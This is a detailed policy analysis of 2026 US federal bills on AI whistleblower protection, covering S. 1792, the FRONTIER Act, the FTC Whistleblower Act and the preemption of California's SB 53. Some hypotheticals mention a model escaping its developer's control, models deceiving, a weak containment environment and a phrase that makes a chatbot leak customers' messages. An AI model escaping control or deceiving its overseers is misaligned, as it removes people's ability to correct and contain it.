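The most important duty is for the largest developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. Employees could then report a company for breaking the safety rules in its published framework, which S. 1792 alone would not let them do. If a company committed in its framework to three weeks of safety testing and cut it to one to meet a launch date, a tester could report a breach of federal law without having to show that the shorter testing had made the model dangerous.

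This would also restore some protection for reports about security, because each developer has to explain in its framework how it secures its unpublished model weights. The engineer who found that former contractors could still log in would have a strong case if the developer had promised to close such accounts promptly, but a weaker one if it had promised only "appropriate" security.

Employees could also report a developer that knowingly misstated a model's catastrophic risks in a public report, concealed a safety incident or denied its auditor access to records. In each case they would need only a reasonable belief that the violation had happened.

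A developer could comply with these rules and still release a model that its own staff considered unsafe, by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly. The auditor might conclude that the safeguards were inadequate, but Bullock notes that the draft may not require the developer to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. An employee who reported the same inadequacy might therefore be describing legal conduct.

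The draft also would not clearly protect an employee who reports an incident before the developer's own reporting deadline. It would require CAISI to set up a confidential way for members of the public, presumably including employees, to report critical safety incidents. The developer would have 15 days to report such an incident itself. If an engineer reports on the third day that a model has escaped the developer's control, the developer has not yet missed its deadline. If it then identifies and fires her, she would have to point to some other violation of law or rely on the disputed cross-reference.

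The new duties would also be temporary, while section 113 has no expiry date. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the duty to comply with them would lapse two years later unless Congress renewed it. After that, an engineer could still report a breach that happened before the duty lapsed, but departing from the framework would no longer be an AI violation by itself.

### Speaking to an auditor

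The draft would require developers to give auditors access to their personnel and records. An audit depends partly on employees answering frankly, but section 113 does not list auditors among the people who may receive a protected disclosure. An auditing firm is not a regulatory agency, even though CAISI licenses it.

An employee could argue that the auditor is an individual "working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct, because the developer hires and pays the auditing firm. The developer would reply that the draft requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry. The employee's argument is reasonable, but she would be safer if she also gave the information to CAISI.

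The auditors' staff would face a similar problem to other outside evaluators, because Section 113, like S. 1792, defines an employer by who pays the worker. It would protect an auditor from retaliation by her own firm, but probably not by a developer that pressed the firm to take her off the audit. Adding auditors to the list of recipients and prohibiting developers from retaliating against them would close both gaps.

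### The FRONTIER Act drops the protections

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the six sponsors included three from each party, and the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the bill as legislative text for one part of the earlier draft.

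That part did not include section 113. None of the nine sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bans retaliation or mentions whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill "fails to provide any avenue for whistleblowers" to report violations of its rules.

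The bill keeps a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, now to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But that official is not required to read the reports, and the channel does not cover breaches of the bill's other rules. Confidentiality also protects an employee only if her employer cannot guess who made the report, and guessing may be easy when only five people knew about the incident.

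The July bill, H.R. 9925, also changed what counts as an incident. Under the June draft, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" counted as an incident, but the bill replaced this with harm that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw a model's safeguards fail before anyone was hurt could have reported an incident under the draft, but under the bill she could do so only if something else had also happened, such as a loss of control or certain kinds of deception by the model.

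The sponsors may have left section 113 out because of committee jurisdiction. H.R. 3460 went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, and a bill that created a new Labor Department complaint process would probably have gone there too. The sponsors kept to matters for the Commerce Department and so avoided giving a third committee the chance to delay their bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) still presented the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so section 113 could return in separate legislation.

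Some critics of the draft got changes they wanted. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's auditing provisions and its narrower preemption of state law. Bullock had criticized the whistleblower section and wanted it strengthened, but the sponsors removed it.

### What H.R. 9925 would still do for whistleblowers

H.R. 9925 would help some whistleblowers indirectly by creating new federal duties, because other laws could protect people who report violations of them. For example, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an engineer in California told the Commerce Department that her company had concealed one, she would be reporting a violation of federal law, which the state's general whistleblower statute already covers. If Congress also passed S. 1792, that bill would automatically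 treat breaches of the FRONTIER Act as AI violations.

This does much less for an employee who sees a disaster coming. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Secretary might well depend on an employee to learn of that risk in time. But creating such a risk would not itself violate the bill until the Secretary issued an order, so the employee might have no violation to report. Laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking would then not protect her, even though her information could justify the bill's strongest measure.

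Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. He was also pressing for a September committee markup, where members amend and vote on a bill. Under a legal duty to contain experimental models, an employee who noticed the weak test environment before the incident could have reported a likely breach of federal law, but she would still have needed another statute to protect her job.

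### The revised FRONTIER Act

By 4 December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would not override stronger state laws. It remains unconfirmed whether the revision protects whistleblowers and, if so, in what words.

Restoring section 113 unchanged would address ARI's complaint about the July bill but not Bullock's complaint about the draft. To address both, the revision would have to prohibit retaliation and expressly protect reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. A new regulator would give employees an expert agency to contact, which S. 1792 does not provide, but would not by itself stop employers from firing them for doing so.

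The table compares the successive texts with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Question | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it prohibit retaliation? | Yes | Yes, in section 113 | No | Unconfirmed |
| Does it protect reports of breaches of federal law? | Yes | Yes, if related to AI | No | Unconfirmed |
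| Does it protect reports of dangers that break no law? | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Only on the broad reading of the cross-reference | No | Unconfirmed |
| Does it protect reports of security weaknesses? | Yes, if they expose state-of-the-art AI to theft | No separate category | No | Unconfirmed |
| Does it create new federal rules for AI developers? | No | Yes, for three years | Yes, with no expiry date | Yes, including an evaluations regime |

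## Other federal bills with whistleblower provisions

The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), a broad House bill from April 2026, contains the whole AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026, a House bill from October, would protect people who report violations of the laws that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, whether or not those violations involve AI.

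Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles for AI regulation but no bill text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft or Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act protects whistleblowers.

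### The American Leadership in AI Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) on 27 April 2026 with Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 3460. Most of the bill deals with other subjects, such as technical standards, research funding, the government's use of AI, and education, but Sections 521 and 522 contain the same definitions, ban on retaliation, complaint procedure, remedies and waiver ban as S. 1792.

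Workers would therefore have the same protection under either bill. The bills also have the same drafting problems. For example, neither expressly applies the AIR21 burdens of proof to lawsuits.

Obernolte released the Great American AI Act draft with Trahan less than six weeks after introducing H.R. 8516 with Lieu. The draft has no category for security weaknesses and does not clearly protect reports of dangers that break no law. Obernolte already had the fuller wording from H.R. 8516, so the omission was probably deliberate, unless he and Trahan thought the draft's cross-reference to the law for federal employees already covered dangers. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called the whistleblower provisions the best-thought-out part of the draft because they covered the whole industry, could not be waived and had no expiry date. The provisions in H.R. 8516 have the same strengths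 and would protect more reports.

H.R. 8516 uses nearly the same term for two different things. Section 321, on tracking AI incidents, defines an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" as a weakness in an AI system or its safeguards that someone could exploit or accidentally trigger. Section 521, on whistleblowers, defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI. Suppose a tester finds that a phrase makes her company's chatbot reveal other customers' messages. This is a vulnerability under section 321 but not section 521, because it doesn't let anyone acquire the chatbot itself.

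If her company fired her for reporting the flaw, she could point to any breach of federal privacy law. She could also argue that she reasonably believed the flaw was a security vulnerability, since another part of the bill defines that term broadly enough to include it. Congress could remove the problem by using the broader definition in both places, which would also protect more reports about models that misbehave or are easy to manipulate.

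Incident tracking under section 321 would be voluntary, so a company would not break the law merely by concealing an incident, whereas the Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. An employee who exposed a concealed incident and sought protection under H.R. 8516 would usually have to show that the incident revealed a danger the company was neglecting.

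Other parts of the bill would give employees slightly more to report. Section 501, for example, would let people sue over the disclosure of fabricated intimate images of them. An employee who found her company's image app publishing such pictures without consent could probably report this as a violation of federal law.

The House referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees, including Education and Workforce, which also has H.R. 3460.

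### The FTC Whistleblower Act

Representatives Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, Trahan, and Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026 on 9 October. According to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees who tell the FTC about violations of consumer protection and antitrust law, and would create incentives for them to come forward. Trahan said that workers who go to the FTC today "take the risk alone". The sponsors timed the introduction to coincide with the release of *The Social Reckoning*, a film about Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook.

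Schakowsky and Trahan introduced an earlier version in November 2024, but it lapsed less than two months later when that Congress ended. The title of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan Reintroduce Legislation to Safeguard Whistleblowers and Consumers* (2024) indicates that this version was itself a second attempt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024* (2024) sets out in detail how such a law could work, although the 2026 bill may differ.

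| Question | AI Whistleblower Protection Act and H.R. 8516 | FTC Whistleblower Act, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| What may a worker report? | AI-related breaches of federal law, neglected dangers from AI, and weaknesses that expose state-of-the-art AI to theft | Violations of any law, rule or final order that the FTC enforces |
| Who has protection? | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, subcontractors, grantees and agents, current or former, as well as contractors' employees and anyone who helps with a report |
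| Who may not retaliate? | Any employer that pays a covered individual | Anyone within the FTC's jurisdiction |
| Who may receive a report? | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act | Federal agencies, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act |
| Where does the worker seek a remedy? | The Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision after 180 days | Federal court directly, or the inspector general procedure for contractors' employees |
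| How much back pay can she recover? | Double | Triple |
| Can she receive a reward? | No | Yes, 10 to 30 percent of certain penalties |

The 2024 bill would help people who work on a company's models but are employed by another company. A staffing firm's employee who worked at an AI developer could sue the developer for retaliation because she works for its contractor. Her warning to a manager at the developer would also count as a protected disclosure. Under S. 1792, she might have neither protection because the developer does not pay her.

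The bill would also prohibit a company from retaliating against someone it suspects of planning a report. It would cover reports made as part of a person's normal duties, which matters for safety testers. Unlike S. 1792, it would also protect workers who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is a violation.

The enforcement provisions of the 2024 bill are also clearer than those in S. 1792. They expressly apply federal employees' burdens of proof, which closely resemble AIR21's, to lawsuits. A separate sentence makes any arbitration agreement signed before the dispute unenforceable in these cases. Workers could go straight to court, so they would not face AIR21's 90-day deadline for filing a complaint, but the bill has the same confusing time limits for lawsuits as S. 1792.

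Two further provisions of the bill would limit what a company can do to a whistleblower who has left. The company she reported could not enforce an agreement that stopped her from practicing her profession, such as a ban on joining a competitor. This would add little in California, where state law already voids most such agreements, but more elsewhere. She would also be immune from civil and criminal liability for her report if she could prove that the bill protected it. This would prevent the company from suing her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but S. 1792 does not clearly prevent such lawsuits.

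### Protection by regulator or by technology

Unlike S. 1792, which would protect reports about AI, the FTC Whistleblower Act would protect reports about violations of laws the FTC enforces. An employee of a navigation company could tell the FTC that her employer was lying to customers without having to establish that its app counted as AI, as long as she reasonably believed that the conduct broke one of those laws.

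Many complaints about AI products would meet that test. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, so an employee could report that her company advertised a chatbot as safe for medical questions after its own tests had shown otherwise. It could also be deceptive for a company to tell customers that outside experts test every model before release and then skip the testing, though breaking an internal rule that customers never saw would not be deceptive.

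An employee could use the FTC bill's protection to report that a company was training models on conversations it had promised to delete. The FTC also enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs companies that compile background and credit reports. *Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes a settlement that the FTC reached with one such company in July 2026. Under the FTC bill, an engineer could report that an AI tool was producing false background checks on job applicants and that her company was ignoring the applicants' complaints.

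The FTC has authority over only some children's safety issues. It enforces a law that requires websites and apps directed at children under 13 to get parental consent before collecting their personal data. An employee could report an AI toy that recorded children without that consent, or a company that misled parents about its age checks. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI executive Ryan Beiermeister raised child-safety concerns before her dismissal. She would have needed to connect those concerns to a suspected violation of this kind, not just express general unease about a product.

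The FTC Act also bans "unfair" practices, which widens the range of reports the FTC bill could protect. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. An employee who warned that a companion chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves could have a strong case even if no specific rule covered chatbots. In this respect the FTC bill comes fairly close to protecting reports of danger.

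It comes less close to covering the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. A model that could help someone attack a water system mainly threatens people who never used the model, and the harm depends on what a criminal does with it. An employee could argue that releasing such a model would be unfair to consumers, but this would stretch a law written to police business practices. The FTC told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that Congress had created it to be "a cop on the beat for our markets". S. 1792, by contrast, expressly mentions national security.

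Reports about model theft would have a similar problem. The FTC has long treated careless protection of customers' personal data as an unfair practice, so an engineer could probably use the FTC bill to report that former contractors can still log in to a server holding customers' conversations. If the server holds only the company's newest model, the same lapse is a clear security vulnerability under S. 1792 but may not violate any law the FTC enforces.

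The FTC's jurisdiction also excludes banks and most nonprofit organizations. A nurse whose nonprofit hospital ignored a diagnostic model's errors would have protection under S. 1792 but probably not under the 2024 FTC bill. S. 1792 would protect an evaluator at a nonprofit research institute from retaliation by the institute, but probably not by a developer whose model she tested without payment. The FTC bill would probably not apply to the institute, but it would apply to the developer if a court treated the institute as the developer's contractor.

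For most AI workers, the FTC bill would protect reports on very few subjects beyond those in S. 1792. The FTC enforces federal laws, so a breach of those laws connected with AI would already be an "AI violation" under S. 1792. The FTC bill would add stronger remedies and cover more people outside a company's payroll. If Congress passed only the FTC bill, employees would gain protection for consumer complaints but would still lack it for many reports of severe danger.

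An advantage of tying protection to a regulator is that the protection expands whenever Congress gives the regulator a new law to enforce. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who also sponsors S. 1792, proposed such a law in March 2026 in a broad draft titled *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. Its table of contents lists no whistleblower section, but the draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The FTC would enforce that duty and set minimum safeguards.

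If the FTC bill and Blackburn's draft both became law, an employee who reported careless chatbot design to the FTC would be protected under the FTC bill. S. 1792 would also expand to cover such reports, because the new duty in Blackburn's draft would be federal law related to AI. But that duty concerns harm to users, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only to other people.

### What a reporting channel adds

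Under S. 1792, no agency would have to look into the danger an employee reported. A regulator with its own whistleblower program can pursue the original problem, ask the employee for further evidence and punish attempts to silence her.

GAO compared what four federal agencies offer whistleblowers and found that all four offer some confidentiality. The FTC offers nothing else. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Internal Revenue Service also pay rewards. The SEC and OSHA investigate retaliation, and OSHA can provide relief to the worker.

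The 2024 bill would have let the FTC act against companies that use contracts to discourage reporting. It would have barred a company from taking "any action" that impeded a person from communicating directly with a federal agency, a law enforcement agency or Congress about a suspected violation. The ban would have covered enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement. The FTC could have treated a breach as a violation of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, so a company would have risked penalties even if it had not yet punished anyone.

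S. 1792 has no such penalty. Under the FTC bill, the whistleblowers who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 could also have complained to a consumer regulator. OpenAI might have argued that merely having a clause in a contract was not an "action" that impeded anyone, but that argument has not protected companies from penalties under the similar securities rule.

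The 2024 bill would also have restricted the FTC from releasing information likely to identify a whistleblower. If another law required the release, the whistleblower would have received advance notice. The FTC could still have shared information with law enforcement agencies. These rules could have prevented the agency from confirming an employer's guess about who made a report.

The 2024 bill differs most from S. 1792 in its rewards. Someone who voluntarily gave the FTC original information would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties collected in a successful case, if the penalties exceeded $1 million. Refunds to customers would not count. If an AI company paid a $20 million penalty and $80 million in refunds, the whistleblower would receive between $2 million and $6 million.

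The Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards in the same range. According to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025*, it awarded more than $60 million in 31 cases in fiscal year 2025, or about $2 million a case. Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was giving up roughly that much when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Rewards of this size could persuade some well-paid researchers to risk reporting, although others would have far more equity at stake.

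Rewards can also bring a regulator better cases. TAF's *Bipartisan CFTC Whistleblower Protection Act Introduced* reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has paid whistleblowers nearly $430 million since 2014 and that its program has led to more than $3.7 billion in penalties. Grassley and three other senators introduced a bill in July 2026 to speed up the CFTC's awards and raise the cap on the fund that pays them from $100 million to $300 million. The 2024 FTC bill would have let the FTC keep adding penalties to its own fund until the balance passed $500 million.

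Rewards are less suited to AI safety than to financial fraud. A regulator can collect a penalty only after a company has broken the law, so an engineer whose warning stopped a dangerous release might earn nothing. Companies could also object that employees would take problems to the FTC before giving managers a chance to fix them, since a report to a manager earns no reward by itself. Congress could partly address this objection by paying the same reward to people who reported internally first and went to the FTC only if the company did not act.

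A program run by one regulator also depends on that regulator's willingness to act. *Consumer Protection Download* notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* allows the president to remove FTC commissioners. A president who opposed an investigation of an AI company could therefore replace the commissioners who supported it. Whistleblowers would usually get no reward without an FTC case, and the agency might also stop acting against restrictive contracts. Protection against retaliation would be more secure, because the 2024 bill would let workers sue their employers without the FTC's help.

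## The dispute over trading state AI laws for federal protection

The Great American AI Act draft combined federal whistleblower protection with preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and Trahan accepted limited preemption in exchange for new federal safety rules. Whistleblower groups had objected to such a trade six months earlier. Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, so if Congress overrides a state's AI rules, employees have fewer violations to report.

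### Two failed attempts in 2025

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill. It would have covered most state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A compromise cut the period to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

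Blackburn, a sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), forced that vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Her own AI draft of March 2026 would displace state laws that conflict with it, so the result does not mean that 99 senators oppose all preemption.

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed, and in December President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set up a task force to do this in court. But Jung (2026) points out in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time,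 and only Congress can preempt state laws broadly.

### The whistleblower groups' letter

On 2 December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organizations and seven individuals wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress. The individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo and Lawrence Lessig. In the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (Transparency International U.S., 2025), they argued that preemption would cost whistleblowers three things:

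- **Standards.** State AI laws define much of what employees can report, such as hidden use of AI in decisions about jobs and housing.
- **Protection for reporting breaches of those standards.** Many states protect employees who report violations of state law, and 47 states recognize claims by workers fired in breach of public policy. Without the AI laws, employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".
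- **Protection for reporting catastrophic risks.** SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects employees who report such risks even when nobody has broken a law.

The signatories strongly supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but wrote that federal protections "must never be traded for preemption".

The letter overstates how much whistleblowers would lose if Congress displaced state AI laws. State whistleblower laws that cover every industry would still protect an AI employee who reported fraud or a breach of federal law. The letter also argues that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would be less effective without state AI laws, because employees would have fewer violations to report. But a breach of state law alone is not an AI violation under the bill, so displacing those laws would not directly reduce what it protects.

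The signatories' argument about enforcement is stronger. An employee who risks her career to send evidence to a state attorney general wants the attorney general to act on it. If Congress has displaced the law that the company broke, she may keep her job while the company continues the conduct she reported.

### The case for one national standard

President Trump said in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Some Democrats also want uniform rules. When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, she said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

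Her staff had applied the same reasoning to whistleblowers in June. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". A federal law would protect an engineer in a state that has no AI law. Federal agencies also have more capacity than states to write and enforce technical rules. Bullock cites Illinois, whose law requires audits of AI developers but gives no state agency express power to write detailed rules for them.

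These are good reasons to have a federal law, but weaker reasons to displace state bans on retaliation. If two states required incompatible safety tests, a developer would have trouble obeying both. But it can easily obey two bans on retaliation, because no state requires it to punish whistleblowers. Congress could set a national minimum and let states protect more reports.

Bullock thinks it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for robust federal rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks to replace state rules on the same subjects. He calls this "one-to-one" preemption. He opposes the draft as written because he expects it to displace much more, including stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

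Bullock does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects on which state laws could be traded for federal protection. By the same logic, Congress could fairly displace California's protection for reports of catastrophic risk only if federal law protected the same reports. The whistleblower provisions in section 113 of the draft do not clearly protect those reports.

### What section 121 would displace

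Section 121 of the draft would bar states and local governments from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" means what a developer does before deploying a model, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

The draft makes three exceptions. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and remedies under the common law (law made by court decisions). They could regulate what happens after a model is deployed, such as how companies offer or use it. They could also use the powers the draft gives them, including enforcing the new federal safety rules.

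Section 121 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says the deadline would force Congress to stay involved as the technology changes. If the section expired, state laws that had not been repealed could probably take effect again.

The preemption is broader than the federal rules that would replace state law. Section 121 covers "any" AI model, while the draft's safety duties apply only to developers that build the largest models and exceed a revenue threshold. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office lists it among the laws the draft would displace and says this would exempt start-ups and open-source developers.

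Timing is also a problem. Section 121 would apply as soon as the draft became law, but the largest developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. In the meantime, an employee whose company ignored its existing framework might be unable to point to a breach of either state or federal law.

How many other state laws would be preempted depends on how courts read "specifically regulating", a phrase that Bullock says no existing preemption law uses. He expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, if a state law were written as a rule for chatbot operators, but they could comply only by having the model retrained,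 a court might find that the law regulates development.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress in June 2026 to reject preemption. They predicted that technology companies would use section 121 in court against laws it was never meant to cover, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They also wrote that the draft had no federal framework to replace state protections. This claim is wrong about catastrophic risk, which the draft covers in detail, but largely right about subjects such as discrimination and training data.

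### Whether a ban on retaliation regulates development

California's general whistleblower statute would almost certainly survive. It protects workers in every industry, so it is a law of general applicability, and Trahan's office says the draft would preserve general "labor and workplace protections".

SB 53 is harder to classify. Its whistleblower provisions are not generally applicable, because they apply to developers of frontier AI and concern risks from those developers' models. But section 121 would displace them only if they regulate model development, which a law specific to AI does not necessarily do.

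The best argument for SB 53's ban on retaliation is that it regulates how a company treats its staff. A developer can comply by not punishing people who report risks, without changing how it trains or tests a model. Even under the broad test that Bullock expects courts to use, the ban looks more like an employment law than a rule about AI development.

A developer could first answer that "development" includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. If a company removes a tester from that work because she keeps objecting, it could argue that California is regulating who makes the decision. That argument would stretch the definition a long way, since any employment law affects who does a company's work.

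The developer's second answer is that SB 53 is a single law and most of it plainly regulates development. If a court accepted this argument, the ban on retaliation would be preempted along with the rest of the law. Courts usually strike only the provisions that conflict with federal law and leave the others in force, but the phrase "any law or regulation" gives the developer's argument some support.

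The sponsors' explanation would help the developer. Trahan's office states that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and it includes whistleblower protection among the standards that would become federal. Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. A court would give the statute's wording more weight than the sponsors' list of frequently asked questions, but might still treat the list as evidence of their intent.

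SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive. But an employee deciding whether to report a catastrophic risk could not be sure of that, and might have to risk her job to find out. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to section 121 that preserves every state law against retaliation.

### What a California employee could report

The table compares reports that an employee of a large AI developer in California might make to a government agency or a supervisor.

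| Subject of the report | California law now | If the draft became law |
|---|---|---|
| The company breaks its published safety framework | Protected | Doubtful for up to a year, then protected while the federal duty lasts |
| The company fails to publish a summary of its training data | Protected | Probably not protected |
| A model poses a catastrophic risk but breaks no law | Protected by SB 53 | Protected if SB 53's ban on retaliation survives |
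| A model poses a serious but smaller danger and breaks no law | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| A product on the market illegally deceives its customers | Protected | Protected |

A broad reading of section 113's cross-reference to the law for federal employees would also give the two reports of lawful dangers federal protection, but courts are unlikely to adopt it.

The draft sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the state laws use largely the same definition, except that they require the harm to come from a single incident. If a tester found that a model gives medical advice that might kill a dozen people, SB 53 would probably not protect her report, and neither would section 113. S. 1792 would protect it if she reasonably believed that her company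 was failing to respond appropriately.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to give them a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Section 113 requires neither, so employees could lose both even if the ban on retaliation survived.

Some California employees would still gain from section 113's stronger remedies, such as a jury trial despite an arbitration agreement. But they could lose protection for warnings about the most severe dangers that don't involve breaking the law. If Congress passed S. 1792 without preempting state law, they would gain the same remedies and keep all their state protections.

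### Preemption in the later bills

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Trahan's office, the new version would override state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework covers. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the broader version, then supported the bill.

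This comes close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock proposed, but it could have left whistleblowers worse off. The July bill dropped section 113, so it offered them no federal protection from retaliation. If a court decided that SB 53's whistleblower provisions dealt with the same catastrophic-risk issues, California employees would lose those provisions too. The sponsors describe the uniform standard as covering "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". "Reporting" there most naturally means reports by companies, but a developer could argue that it includes reports by employees.

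By 4 December 2026, preemption had largely disappeared from the leading proposals. None of the three main frontier AI bills (the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act) would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

A rule that preserves "stronger" state laws should protect SB 53's whistleblower provisions if the federal law has none. The comparison is harder if both laws protect whistleblowers. A state law might cover fewer workers than the federal one but more kinds of danger, and a court would have to decide whether it was stronger. Congress could avoid the question by letting workers use whichever law helps them more.

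Preemption could still return in exchange for Republican votes. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. But at least one Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, is backing the SAFE AI Act draft, which would not preempt stronger state laws.

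## Supporters, opponents and prospects in Congress

Whistleblower protection has attracted members of Congress who disagree about most other AI policy, including preemption. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) has sponsors from both parties and met little open opposition when it was introduced. Neither chamber has voted on it, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law by then.

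### The sponsors and their reasons

Grassley introduced S. 1792 with Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz. Slotkin joined later, bringing the Senate sponsors to three Republicans and four Democrats. In the House, Obernolte introduced H.R. 3460 with Lieu. BillTrack50 lists six more cosponsors: Democrats Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Josh Harder, Mike Levin and Eugene Vindman, and Republican John Moolenaar. The coalition is politically broad but small, with 15 of the 535 voting members of Congress.

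Sen. Chuck Grassley has worked on whistleblower law for four decades. Luskin traces Grassley's interest to 1986, when the senator helped revive the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the money recovered. Grassley values whistleblowers largely because they inform Congress. In an interview published by his office, he said that he deals most often with whistleblowers who work in government. When he introduced S. 1792, he called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the AI industry. This view may help explain why the bill protects a report to any member of Congress but not to a newspaper.

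Coons and Schatz emphasized how little outsiders know about the risks of AI. Coons's office linked the bill to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give regulators, researchers and the public information that only technology companies now have. Schatz said "we need to know about the risks" because AI is developing so fast.

In the announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, Obernolte made a national security argument for protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities, saying it was about more than workplace fairness. But a year later, he and Trahan left such reports out of the Great American AI Act draft.

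Distrust of large technology companies is probably another reason for support, although neither announcement includes a statement from Blackburn, Klobuchar or Hawley. Blackburn has proposed making chatbot developers take reasonable care to prevent harm to users. Hawley wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Blumenthal.

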